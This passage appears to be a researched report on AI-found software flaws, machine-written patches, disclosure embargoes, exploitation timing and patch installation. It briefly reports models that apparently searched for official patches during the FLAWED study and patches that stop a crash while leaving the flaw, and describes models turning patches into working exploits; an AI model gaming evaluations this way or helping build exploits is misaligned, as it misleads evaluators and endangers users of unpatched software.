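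Both companies have a commercial interest in the argument. Anthropic sells access to its models and a code-scanning product, so it benefits if customers believe that Claude finds many dangerous flaws. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, including which ones attackers are using, and benefits if customers believe that most newly found flaws can wait. Their definitions and public records are therefore better evidence than their headlines.

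### Overdue reports

The November 2 totals were still the latest available when EconoTimes repeated them at the end of the month. By then, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), which also announced the shorter deadlines for 2027, had given maintainers another 30 days to deal with overdue high-severity and critical flaws. After that, the company plans to publish the reports on these flaws even if no patch exists.

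Publishing a flaw would tell users and attackers about it at the same time. Without a patch, users could only switch off the affected feature, block access to it or stop using the software. Anthropic's justification is that other people are independently finding the same flaws more often as models improve, but it does not say how often this happens. Some attackers may already know about flaws in the backlog if rediscovery is common. If it is still rare, publishing an unpatched flaw could expose users to attacks that would not otherwise have happened.

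## Whether machine-written fixes are correct and accepted, 2025 and 2026

A language model can write a candidate patch for a few dollars, so a shortage of patches does not explain the backlog of unfixed flaws. Someone still has to confirm that each patch is correct, and the project's maintainers have to accept and release it. In 2026, several research groups measured how often machine-written patches are correct. Evidence on acceptance comes mainly from projects such as curl, whose maintainers publish the reports they receive and their decisions on them.

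### Why passing the tests proves little

An automatic check of a patch usually replays the input from the bug report and then runs the project's existing tests. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes a flaw in the programming language PHP for which two patches pass both steps but only one is correct.

PHP's range function lists the values between two endpoints. The call range(9.9, []) crashed because the function treated the second endpoint, an empty list, as text. PHP's developers corrected the rule that decides when to treat the endpoints as text. A more defensive patch leaves that rule unchanged and reports an error if either endpoint is not text. It stops the crash, but it also rejects range(9.9, '0'), which PHP should accept by converting the text to a number. None of PHP's existing tests covered that case.

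Le and colleagues collected 112 old bugs whose developers had added a test along with their repair, and used those tests to grade machine-written patches. Models often stopped the crash but did much worse on the developers' tests, and newer models did only slightly better on them. Tests can also reject valid repairs. In *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated*, giovannigatti (2026) found five that did so in a small benchmark. Correcting them raised each model's score by 3 to 7 percentage points.

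Many wrong patches add a check where the program crashed without fixing the mistake that caused the crash. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from mruby, a compact version of the Ruby language. The code that prepares a function's arguments sometimes packed them wrongly, which made the code that reads them crash. An agent added a check to the code that reads them. This stopped the reported crash, but a similar operation on lists still read outside its memory, and some calls now ran with the wrong arguments without giving an error.

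Shen and colleagues built a benchmark of 213 such cases from 32 C and C++ projects, choosing flaws whose cause was in a different place in the code from the crash. About a quarter of the agents' patches on an older benchmark closely matched the developers' own, so to keep models from reciting known answers, the team moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the code around it. The table shows the share of tasks on which each of five agents, out of the eleven tested, passed increasingly strict checks.

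| Agent | Stopped the supplied crash | Also stopped related crashes | Also kept the program's behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| ATLANTIS | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| Buttercup | 72.3% | 58.2% | 42.7% |
| RoboDuck | 46.5% | 39.9% | 29.6% |

These flaws are deliberately harder than average, so agents would probably do better on everyday bugs than the last column suggests. The drop from the first column to the last matters more, because judging Codex only by the supplied crash would make repair look like a nearly solved problem.

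Checking only whether a fix stops the supplied crash also understates progress. With the same agent software, GPT-5 stopped 96.2% of the supplied crashes and GPT-5.6 Sol 98.1%, but the share of tasks fully solved rose from 42.3% to 58.2%. That is a larger improvement than Le and colleagues found, perhaps because they tested older models.

### The FLAWED study

In May 2026, researchers at the password manager company 1Password began testing models on six serious flaws that defenders would have wanted to fix quickly. The flaws were in the Linux kernel, the Chrome browser, the mail server Exim and three other programs. Keith Hoodlet, one of the researchers, explains the choice in the interview *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026). All six flaws were less than two months old, so the models were unlikely to have seen the official fixes in training. Fully repairing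 each one also required changes in several places.

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, using the access that OpenAI and Anthropic give to vetted security staff. For each vulnerability, the researchers wrote nine prompts, some of which deliberately gave wrong information about the cause or the repair, as real bug reports sometimes do. They ran every prompt 20 times in each of three setups, producing 540 patches per model for each vulnerability and 6,480 in all. They then excluded 400 attempts in which a model had apparently looked for the official patch.

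The researchers had expected more than 67% of the patches to be clean. The table shows their results, with the breakdown of failures taken from TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*.

| Outcome | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else that mattered | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but changed the program's behavior | 20.1% |
| Left at least one way to exploit the flaw | 49.3% |
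| Fixed the flaw but added a new one | 2.3% |
| Left the flaw open and added a new one | 2.2% |

The researchers called such patches "fix-like artifacts with embedded defects", or FLAWED. The share of clean patches rose only to 31% even when the prompt contained only correct information. It fell to 15% when the prompt misstated the cause or the repair, so an inaccurate bug report can roughly halve the chance of a good patch.

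More than a third of the patches in the first two rows were also fragile. One of the six flaws was in Spring AI, a Java toolkit for building AI applications, which passed text from users to a component that could run it as code. Both models often patched this by neutralizing certain characters in the text first, which works only until an attacker finds a way to do without those characters. The better repair replaces the component with a restricted one that cannot run dangerous code.

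The study covered only six flaws, and the success rate varied widely among them. After publication, critics told 1Password that the default tool settings and cost limits may have limited the agents' performance. The study is good evidence that current models often fail on complicated new flaws, but it provides little evidence about simple ones, such as a missing length check.

An attempt cost $2.11 on average with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8. At a 26% success rate, that comes to roughly $10 per clean patch. But the buyer receives about four patches for that $10 and has to work out which one is clean.

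### General coding agents against specialized systems

The finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge spent two years designing ways to organize models for repair. In *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (March 2026), Xu, Sheng and colleagues tested whether those designs helped. They took 19 of the contest's Java flaws, all from challenges involving a single code change, and gave each system the change and a working proof of the flaw.

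Researchers rebuilt three of the finalists' designs: a fixed sequence of steps, a single agent that plans its own work, and a team of agents with separate roles. The best of these, a team of agents using GPT-5, repaired 13 of 19 flaws. Claude Code, which has no special design for security, repaired 16. It generated far more output and took longer, but was less likely to get stuck repeating itself. The specialized designs repaired some flaws that Claude Code missed.

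Xu and colleagues counted a patch as correct if it stopped the crash and passed the project's tests. Zhang and colleagues had experts review Claude Code's patches for flaws from the contest, and 38% of the patches that passed such checks were wrong. At that rate, only about 10 of the 16 repairs would be correct. The ranking is more reliable than the counts, because the best general agents also outperformed the three leading contest systems when Shen and colleagues applied stricter checks.

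### Which checks catch the errors

Fuzzing around the original crash is the easiest way to improve patch testing. Shen and colleagues ran two ten-minute searches per flaw. One started from the supplied input and followed the same path through the program before branching off, and it found a median of 33 more crashing inputs. The other used ordinary fuzzing and found four. About one in six of the Codex patches that had stopped the supplied crash failed when tested against these extra inputs.

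Checking that a patch preserves the program's behavior exposed even more of the Codex errors, but this check is harder to do outside a benchmark. Shen and colleagues compared each patched program with a version they had repaired by hand, which a maintainer facing a new flaw does not have. The maintainer can instead compare the patched program with the old one on harmless inputs. This would catch the contest patch that rewrote relative links in archives as absolute ones. It would not help with mruby, where the old program already gave wrong results on some inputs that did not crash it, so the comparison would flag a correct patch for changing those results.

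When Shen and colleagues raised the agents' spending limit from $5 per task to as much as $25, the agents solved hardly any more tasks.

CodeMender, an agent Google announced in October 2025, checks its patches with fuzzing and mathematical solvers, and by comparing the program's behavior before and after the change. A second model looks through the differences for side effects, and CodeMender revises the patch if that model finds any. Google's researchers review the remaining patches before sending them to a project. Between April and October 2025, CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, some as large as 4.5 million lines of code, according to Google's figures in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026). This shows that maintainers will accept machine-written fixes, but it doesn't give an acceptance rate, because the total leaves out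 any patches that maintainers declined.

When 1Password asked for comments, Anthropic similarly recommended verifying patches by running the program instead of reading the code, and keeping human experts as the final reviewers for now.

### Forty-five reports for curl

Daniel Stenberg has led the curl project for almost thirty years. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) says security reports went from "stupid AI slop", which led the project to close its bug bounty, to "high quality chaos" from about March 2026. By then AI was also helping curl. In a passage quoted in flyingpenguin's *cURL Toe to Toe With Mythos*, Stenberg credits tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI with prompting 200 to 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more CVEs.

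Correct reports take maintainers more time than worthless ones, which they only have to reject, because a correct report also requires a patch, a test, an advisory and a release. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced an October 14 release that fixed 22 flaws. The team brought the release forward by a few weeks because one of the flaws was serious.

In October 2026 Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which sends findings to projects without human review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes it as an optional fast track for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, maintainers can set which inputs the scanner treats as untrusted and how it rates severity, and can pause the reports. No 90-day deadline applies unless Anthropic later validates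 a finding.

Before the launch, professional testers checked 97 of the scanner's high-severity and critical findings from 48 projects. They judged 85 fit to report, 11 genuine but already known or repeated, and one invalid. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL said AI reports had been "appalling" 18 months earlier, but Anthropic's were now as good as those from people. Arapov particularly valued reports with a working exploit, because an engineer can confirm them at once.

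curl enrolled, and on November 5 it received 45 suspected vulnerabilities in a single email, along with 23 ordinary bugs. Four days later VulnCheck reported that curl had rejected 19 of the 34 published so far, confirmed six and not yet assessed nine, and took this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's accuracy. The project's initial verdict on all 45 is in Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*:

| curl's verdict | Reports |
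|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the scanner's 45 findings in curl, 41 (91%) were therefore real problems and five (11%) were vulnerabilities. Most of the 19 rejections that VulnCheck counted must have been of real bugs that curl did not consider security flaws. curl had also recently become stricter about what it accepts as a low-severity vulnerability. These results do not contradict the test of 97 findings, because that test covered only serious findings and the scanner had rated 44 of the 45 in curl as low severity.

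Although a high share of the reported bugs were real, curl's maintainers still had a lot of work to do. Some of the proposed patches were almost exactly what the project needed, but more often a maintainer had to read an overlong report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open when Stenberg wrote. Users had never run into most of them, and Stenberg said the project might reconsider taking part if later findings were as trivial.

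The fix proposed in one report to curl would have replaced correct code with a version that introduced the vulnerability being reported.

### Ninety-nine checked reports for six projects

GitHub and its owner Microsoft tried the opposite approach in a pilot called Codename MDASH. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) reports that the pilot reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects. The Taiwanese news service 商傳媒 describes the steps in *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026). Microsoft's security model scanned the code, and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed each remaining problem by hand and worked out a specific repair before anyone contacted the maintainers.

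By November 15 the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws (56%) and released 14 of the fixes. At the start of that month, Anthropic knew of patches for 12% of its reports. Trail of Bits, the company behind Buttercup, runs a program that supplies fixes across 70 codebases. It counts 2,036 potential bugs reported, 1,357 confirmed, 466 fixes merged and 213 fixes waiting for a decision. The merged fixes equal 23% of the potential bugs reported, which is between the other two rates, and about two-thirds of the fixes listed as merged or waiting.

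Checking explains only part of the pilot's lead. The six participating projects were prominent ones, including the web framework Express and the image software ImageMagick, and all had already received money from a GitHub security fund. They got about 16 reports each and knew somebody was waiting for the results. Even so, 56% within a short pilot is a good start. GitHub (2023) put the long-run share of reports that maintainers fix at about 80%, and at 96% for reports from its own security team. These figures appear to count fixes at the end of an advisory process and to cover far fewer reports.

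The researchers spent about two days per project on the manual checks, or roughly an hour per report if that means two days of one person's work. An ImageMagick maintainer said that reading and understanding an ordinary report used to take 30 minutes to an hour before any repair could start. On these figures, the pilot moved the checking from maintainers to Microsoft's paid staff but did not make it much quicker.

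Most projects have nobody to take that work over. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*, a guide from a Linux Foundation program, says that mostly unpaid volunteers assess the reports, write the fixes and ship the releases. Open-source funding is also very uneven. Zorz notes that the Linux Foundation took in $292 million in 2024, while the Apache Software Foundation, whose projects rely on volunteers and sponsors, took in $2.4 million. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed $35 million in credits to open-source security work in August 2026. Credits pay for model use, but a Netty maintainer in the GitHub pilot said that the scarce resource is maintainers' time.

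### Should machines merge their own fixes?

In all of these programs, a person decides whether to merge each fix. Letting software merge its own patches would remove human review, the step maintainers have least time for. This would help most when attackers already know of a flaw, because users remain exposed during review.

Some flaws also have a standard repair. Tim Jarret of the security company Veracode told CyberScoop that automation can easily patch SQL injection. This flaw occurs when a program pastes a user's text into a database command, which lets an attacker enter text that changes the command. The usual repair sends the text separately from the command, so the database never runs it as an instruction. But Jarret said cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a script to run in another visitor's browser, often needs a person to fix it because attackers can exploit one such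 bug in several ways.

Human reviewers also make mistakes. Shen and colleagues found that some official security fixes had not removed the cause of the flaw. A system that submits only high-confidence patches can be very accurate. Shellphish's system got all 11 of its contest patches right, partly because it attempted few repairs.

The evidence against general automatic merging is stronger. In tests by Shen and colleagues, 39% of the Codex patches that stopped the supplied crash were wrong. The 1Password researchers concluded that patches without human review do more harm than good on average. An incomplete patch in open-source code is particularly bad because it shows attackers where the flaw is while the project marks it as fixed. If curl had merged changes automatically, a fix based on the scanner's backwards report could have introduced a new vulnerability.

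Faster merging also helps less than it appears to, because it does not shorten the window of exposure for a flaw no attacker knows about.

Automatic merging makes most sense when attackers are already exploiting a flaw that has a standard repair, in an online service whose owner runs the only copy. If the patch breaks something, the owner can restore the previous version within minutes. Automatic merging makes much less sense for the printer library, because a bad patch could stay in manufacturers' products long after the volunteer withdrew it.

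## Time to exploit against time to install, 2018 to 2026

When attackers learn of a flaw from its patch, a machine's window of exposure is the time to install minus the time to exploit. Several organizations publish figures for one period or the other, but they start counting from different events and cover different flaws, so subtracting one published average from another would be misleading.

### An average below zero

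Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins, keeps the best-known record of time to exploit. The average was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Mandiant later reported 32 days for 2021 and 2022, 5 days for 2023 and −1 day for 2024. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of more than 500,000 hours of investigations, estimates −7 days for 2025.

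Mandiant counts from the release of the patch to the first known attack, so zero-day attacks count as negative numbers. A few that began long before the patch can pull the average below zero. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws 10 days after the patch and a tenth flaw 160 days before it. The average is (9 × 10 − 160) ÷ 10, or −7 days, even though owners had 10 days to install the patch for nine of the ten flaws. Exploitation may routinely come before the patch, as Kutscher concludes from Mandiant's −7, but the average alone does not establish that.

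The average also covers only flaws that attackers are known to have used. It leaves out most flaws, which attackers never use, and those used in zero-day attacks that nobody has discovered yet.

The fall in average time to exploit below zero is poor evidence of AI's effect. Kutscher does not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches, and blames most successful intrusions on ordinary human and organizational failures. Spies were also using more zero-days against routers and other network equipment, which would lower the average whether or not they used AI.

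### Fewer zero-days, more attacks in the first month

VulnCheck measures the delay from the date a flaw's CVE entry appears to the first known attack. Its *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) explains that the CVE date stands in for when defenders often learn of a flaw. The next table groups the counts in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) by this delay.

| First known attack | Flaws first exploited in 2025 | Flaws first exploited in January–June 2026 |
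|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days later | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days later | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year later | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |
| Total | 884 | 495 |

The median delay fell from 120 days to 80. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, interprets this as faster exploitation, but the share of flaws attacked within a month of publication barely changed, from 38% to 39%. Among those flaws, fewer attacks began before publication and more began after it. In the first half of 2026, attackers began using 75 flaws between 1 and 31 days after publication, nearly as many as in all of 2025. Installing patches quickly can stop these attacks, so this shift makes quick installation more valuable.

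The lower median doesn't prove that attackers work faster. New CVEs rose by 45% from the previous half-year, while newly exploited flaws rose by 10%. When new flaws make up a larger share of known flaws, they will also make up a larger share of exploited ones, even if attackers take as long as before.

VulnCheck can also start counting late. Willison (2026) quotes Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, as saying that GitHub used to assign a CVE number in two or three days but now takes three or four weeks. The project therefore releases fixes before it receives their CVE numbers. If an attacker studied one of those fixes and attacked ten days later, VulnCheck would probably record the attack as happening before the CVE was published, even though the patch was already available.

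For every 100 CVEs published in the first half of 2026, VulnCheck learned of only 1.4 newly exploited flaws. Garrity found evidence of attacks on a similar share of AI-found flaws, 14 of 1,061 (1.3%). System owners could therefore delay most patches if they knew which flaws attackers would choose.

### How AI shortens the step from patch to attack

Working out an attack from a patch used to take a specialist, who could study only a few patches at a time. A language model can read the patch and the code around it, try an attack on a private copy of the unpatched version, and use the errors to correct the attack. An attacker can have a model do this for every change in hundreds of projects.

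The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a researcher who used a language model to help build a working exploit from patches to React, a popular toolkit for websites. The work took half an hour, while experienced specialists used to need days. This was one demonstration, by someone who already knew how such attacks work.

Decoy servers record when real attackers arrive. Sysdig (2026), a security company, ran one with a newly announced flaw and recorded the first attack 12 hours and 31 minutes after GitHub listed the advisory widely, although nobody had published an exploit. The attacker may have had three and a half days, because the project had posted the advisory on its own page about three days before that listing. The timing does not show whether the attacker used AI.

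AI companies can refuse dangerous requests or limit access to their strongest models, but only on their own services. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, so anyone with enough computing power can run it privately. The Next Web reported in October that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above the previous model's 33%.

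### Secrecy before release

Open-source developers call the private stage of coordinated disclosure an *embargo*. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) argues that embargoes no longer give users extra time.

Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge, helps maintain software for the programming language OCaml. In August 2026, somebody privately reported a flaw in cohttp, an OCaml library for web servers, that could let outsiders reach files beyond the intended folder. Madhavapeddy posted a fix publicly so that others could review it. Review normally takes a few days, and a release follows a week or two later. About ten minutes after the fix appeared, Madhavapeddy's own website received requests that matched the flaw.

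Before posting the fix, Madhavapeddy had asked a coding agent to look for this general kind of mistake in the affected code. Claude Fable refused. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, found several related flaws, and the agent wrote a working attack on a test server in under a minute. Madhavapeddy concludes that an embargo can fail before any patch is public, because it protects users only if outsiders need the details to find the flaw. An agent needs only a rough idea of where to look, which it could get from a question on a mailing list or an odd change in a forgotten copy of the code.

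The ten-minute figure is weaker evidence than the test with the agent. The figure comes from one site's records, and automated scanners constantly try such requests on servers everywhere, so the timing could be a coincidence. Madhavapeddy also cites a 2024 experiment in which an agent based on GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known flaws when it had their public descriptions, and 7% without them. The difference shows how much those descriptions help an agent, but they contain far more information than a rumor does.

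A Linux embargo failed in May 2026 because the fix was visible. The developers had repaired a serious flaw in the public code without mentioning security, while a closed group prepared for the announcement. jericho.blog's *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (2026) recounts how an outside expert linked to the change without comment. Another researcher worked out what it repaired and published an exploit on May 7, five days before the embargo was due to end. People spotted this change by reading the code, as they could have done ten years earlier, but models make it practical to read every change this way.

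Some maintainers have begun to stop keeping newly found flaws secret. In an April message to a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026), Jeremy Stanley was tempted to assume that anyone could easily rediscover a flaw found with a language model, and to stop handling such flaws under embargo. A later message in Openwall's archive lists the Linux kernel and three DNS servers (programs that look up internet addresses) among the projects whose maintainers seemed to agree. Without an embargo, companies that distribute the software lose the chance to have their own updates ready on the day of the announcement.

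### How long installation takes

The broadest figures on how long organizations take to install fixes come from the yearly breach report of Verizon, an American telecommunications company. The report covers flaws in the catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Organizations have the strongest reason to fix these flaws, but CyberScoop reports that the more than 13,000 organizations in the study fully fixed only 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

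Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, putting exploitation ahead of stolen credentials for the first time in the report's 19 years. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) attributes this to slow patching and notes that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws, so, as with Mandiant's figures, AI is not the obvious cause.

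Qualys, a security company that supplied some of Verizon's data, reports a median of only 9 days from detecting a flaw to closing it (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*). The two medians probably differ because Qualys counts each flaw on each machine separately, while Verizon counts until an organization has fixed the flaw on every machine. A company with 100 affected machines might fix the typical one in 9 days but need 43 days to fix them all.

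Abbasi also tracks how many of these cases remain open after CISA lists a flaw. In 2025, 35% were still open on day 28, up from 27% in 2024, and 9% had no prospect of a fix in the near future. The total number of cases also rose, from 296 million to 527 million, which implies that organizations closed more of them within 28 days, about 343 million compared with about 216 million the year before.

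Verizon's researchers suggest from the data that patching may have a "speed of light", or maximum speed, when it depends on human approval. Abbasi concludes that only automation can close the gap, a conclusion in which Qualys has a commercial interest. If organizations really closed nearly 60% more cases in a year, they had not reached a fixed limit, though part of the increase may come from having more machines in the data.

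Government deadlines have helped speed up patching. In 2023, The Record reported that US federal agencies had cut by 72% the share of known exploited flaws that stayed open for 45 days or more. According to The Record, the security company Bitsight later found that agencies bound by CISA's deadlines were 63% more likely than other organizations to meet them.

In June 2026, CISA (2026) replaced those rules with a directive that sets deadlines by risk. An agency considers whether outsiders can reach the machine, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. CyberScoop reports that if a flaw meets all four criteria, the agency must fix it within three days and check for signs that attackers have already broken in. Agencies have until December 7, 2026, to adopt this deadline, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based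 Vulnerability Management* (2026). Paubox reports that at one large agency CISA examined, 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade.

Hospitals may be much slower. Jen Roberts, who heads an office at ARPA-H, the health research agency that helped run the AI Cyber Challenge, said that health care takes 491 days on average to patch software. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws*, which quotes Roberts, does not explain the calculation. A few devices that wait many years can also raise the average, so it should not be taken as the wait for a typical hospital computer.

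Owners often have a reason to delay installing patches. In a Linux Foundation survey of 308 people who work on software security, the most common reasons for postponing a fix were the risk of breaking something (28%) and lack of time (22%). OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) also reports that 83% were concerned about the work of handling a high volume of updates, while 44% felt prepared for it. Better patches would therefore speed up installation more than a larger number of patches would.

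### Fixes that never reach a release

Maintainers sometimes repair a flaw before owners have anything to install. Developers usually make changes in a project's main copy, while users run a numbered release, perhaps from the year before. Somebody has to copy a security fix into each release that the project still supports, a step programmers call *backporting*.

Roi Nisimi of Orca Security scanned open-source projects for fixes that had reached the main branch but not the latest release. He says in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) that the scan's results are "in the thousands" and include serious flaws in well-known projects. He does not say how many of the results maintainers have confirmed.

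The maintainers usually knew they were fixing a vulnerability. Many of the changes named the security advisory, which made them easy to find. But only the maintainers know which releases they still support, so backporting is largely manual, and small projects tend to put new features first. Some maintainers had set up a label that would trigger backporting automatically and then forgot to apply it.

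Such a gap is worse for users than an unnoticed flaw, because attackers can study the public repair while even owners who promptly install every release remain exposed. Phones were similarly exposed during the 339 days between SQLite's repair and Android's public fix.

### A model of exposure

A simple model shows how installation speed and attack speed work together. Suppose that every machine without the patch has the same chance of receiving it on any given day, and that half of all machines have it after *h* days. If attacks begin *t* days after the release, then:

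share of machines still exposed = (1/2)^(*t* ÷ *h*)

If half the machines install the patch within 30 days (*h* = 30), the share still unpatched after one day (*t* = 1) is (1/2)^(1/30), or 98%. If half install it within 2 days, the share is (1/2)^(1/2), or 71%. The table gives the share for other cases.

| Time for half of machines to install | Attack after 12 hours | After 1 day | After 5 days | After 30 days |
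|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 84% | 71% | 18% | under 0.1% |
| 9 days | 96% | 93% | 68% | 10% |
| 30 days | 99% | 98% | 89% | 50% |
| 340 days | over 99% | over 99% | 99% | 94% |

The 9 days in the second row match the Qualys median. The 30 days are an assumption, but not an especially pessimistic one, because Telecompetitor cites an earlier estimate that organizations take 55 days to fix half of their critical flaws. In this model, if machines take an average of 491 days to get the patch, 94% would still be exposed after a month and half after 340 days.

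The formula does not include the time a maintainer spends writing the patch. Suppose that attackers learn of a flaw from the patch and strike a day later. If the maintainer takes two weeks to write the patch, the attack comes on day 15. If an AI system writes it in 45 minutes, as in DARPA's contest, the attack comes on day 1. In both cases, 98% of machines are still exposed when *h* is 30, and 71% when *h* is 2.

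Quick repair does help if attackers are already using the flaw, because every machine is exposed until a patch exists. After the release, a machine in this model waits an average of *h* ÷ 0.693 days to be patched, which is 43 days when *h* is 30 and 2.9 days when *h* is 2. If the patch takes two weeks to write, average exposure is 57 days in the slow case and 17 in the fast one. Writing it in 45 minutes instead helps owners who already install patches quickly the most, cutting their average exposure by about 83%, compared with 24% for slow owners.

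Faster installation helps most when attackers need a few days to strike. If they strike after 5 days, cutting *h* from 30 days to 2 lowers the share of exposed machines from 89% to 18%. If they strike after 12 hours, the same cut lowers the share only from 99% to 84%, though machines that escape the first attack stay exposed for a much shorter time.

Real installation slows down more than the model assumes, because the remaining machines are often hard to update or neglected. A curve fitted to Qualys's figure of 35% still open on day 28 has an *h* of about 18 days and leaves only 3% of cases open on day 90, but Qualys expects 9% to stay open for the foreseeable future. Attackers can search the internet for those machines at any time, so their owners remain at risk even when the average is low.

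### Updates that nobody has to remember

Chrome is a good example of how far a vendor can shorten these delays, because Google controls both the code and the updates. Chrome's code is public, so attackers can study a fix before users have it. Google's *An update on Chrome security updates* (2023) reports that the average time between a public fix and its release was 35 days until 2020, when Chrome began updating every two weeks and the average fell to around 15 days. Google moved to weekly updates in 2023.

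By July 2026, Google took one to two days to sort security flaws in Chrome and write, test and release the fixes, according to its paper *Stronger with every update* (2026). The company was trying out two security releases a week. Two versions of Chrome that summer contained 1,072 security fixes, more than the previous 23 versions combined. AI models now draft fixes for most flaws.

A downloaded Chrome update still does nothing until the browser restarts, and Google says this wait can add considerably to the risk. On Apple computers, Chrome now restarts by itself if an update is waiting and no windows are open. Google is also developing a way to replace parts of the browser while it runs. It has not published how long users typically wait to restart, so the effect on time to install is unknown.

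Chrome still offers a slower channel for organizations that must test each version before installing it. That choice makes sense after CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024, and a failed browser is easier to replace than the software in a factory or an infusion pump. Most devices that contain the printer library have no comparable update system.

### Blocking rules and containment

When nobody can install a patch in time, a filter in front of the software can sometimes block attacks. For the printer library, a network filter could discard any message with a name longer than 63 bytes. The flaw would remain, but the owner could protect every printer behind the filter within minutes, without changing any of them. The filter may fail to recognize a disguised attack, and it can't stop a message sent from inside the office.

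In March 2021, attackers were breaking into Microsoft Exchange, a mail server that many organizations run themselves. Microsoft released patches on March 2 and, on March 15, a one-click tool for applying a temporary block. It said that 92% of the Exchange servers it could see on the internet had either the patch or the block by March 22. In the exposure model, that corresponds to half of the servers gaining protection in about five and a half days, far faster than usual.

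Microsoft did not distinguish servers with the block from those with the patch, and worldwide publicity must have led many owners to act faster. By then, attackers had taken control of servers at tens of thousands of organizations, and neither the block nor the patch removes an intruder who is already inside.

Hurried blocking rules can also cause failures. On December 5, 2025, Cloudflare changed its filters to catch attacks on a newly published React flaw. The change triggered an error that disrupted about 28% of the web traffic the company handled. The disruption lasted only about 25 minutes because Cloudflare could undo the change centrally.

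*Automated containment* limits the harm after an attacker gets in. Security software on an organization's computers looks for signs of an intrusion, such as one account suddenly encrypting files on many machines. When the signs are strong enough, it disables the account or cuts the affected computer off from the network without waiting for a person. This works even if nobody knows which flaw the attacker used, so it gives some protection against zero-days.

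Human responders often have too little time to act themselves. Criminals who specialize in breaking in often pass their access to another group, which then steals or encrypts data. Kutscher reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The second group may take longer to do its damage, but the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so a minor alert may be the only warning.

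The best-known figures on containment come from Microsoft, which sells such a system. In 2024 it reported that its customers' encounters with ransomware directed by human attackers had risen 2.75-fold in a year, while the share of attacks that reached the encryption stage had fallen by about two-thirds over two years. Microsoft partly credited automatic containment for the fall. It had no comparable group of customers without the system, and better backups or quicker staff could explain some of the change. Still, the share fell as encounters rose, which is what one would expect if containment works.

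Containment depends on software that can watch the machine. Routers and other devices at the edge of a network often cannot run it. Kutscher describes spies who chose such devices for this reason and stayed hidden for nearly 400 days. Ransomware groups have also begun to destroy backups and attack the systems that control many virtual machines at once, so one missed intrusion does more damage. A false alarm can do harm too, by locking a hospital out of its own computers, but staff can usually reverse the lockout within minutes, which they usually cannot do with a bad patch.

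### The outages of November 2026

Between November 11 and 17, 2026, failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. That same week, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures, and Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage.

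The exception was the NSA's outage, which the US director of national intelligence attributed to hurried patching of flaws that AI had found. That explanation comes from one official, without published technical details, and covers only one of the failures. If it is right, the outage is an example of the risk that security staff in the Linux Foundation's survey most often gave as their reason for postponing a fix.

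## Whether automation favours defenders, in software and beyond

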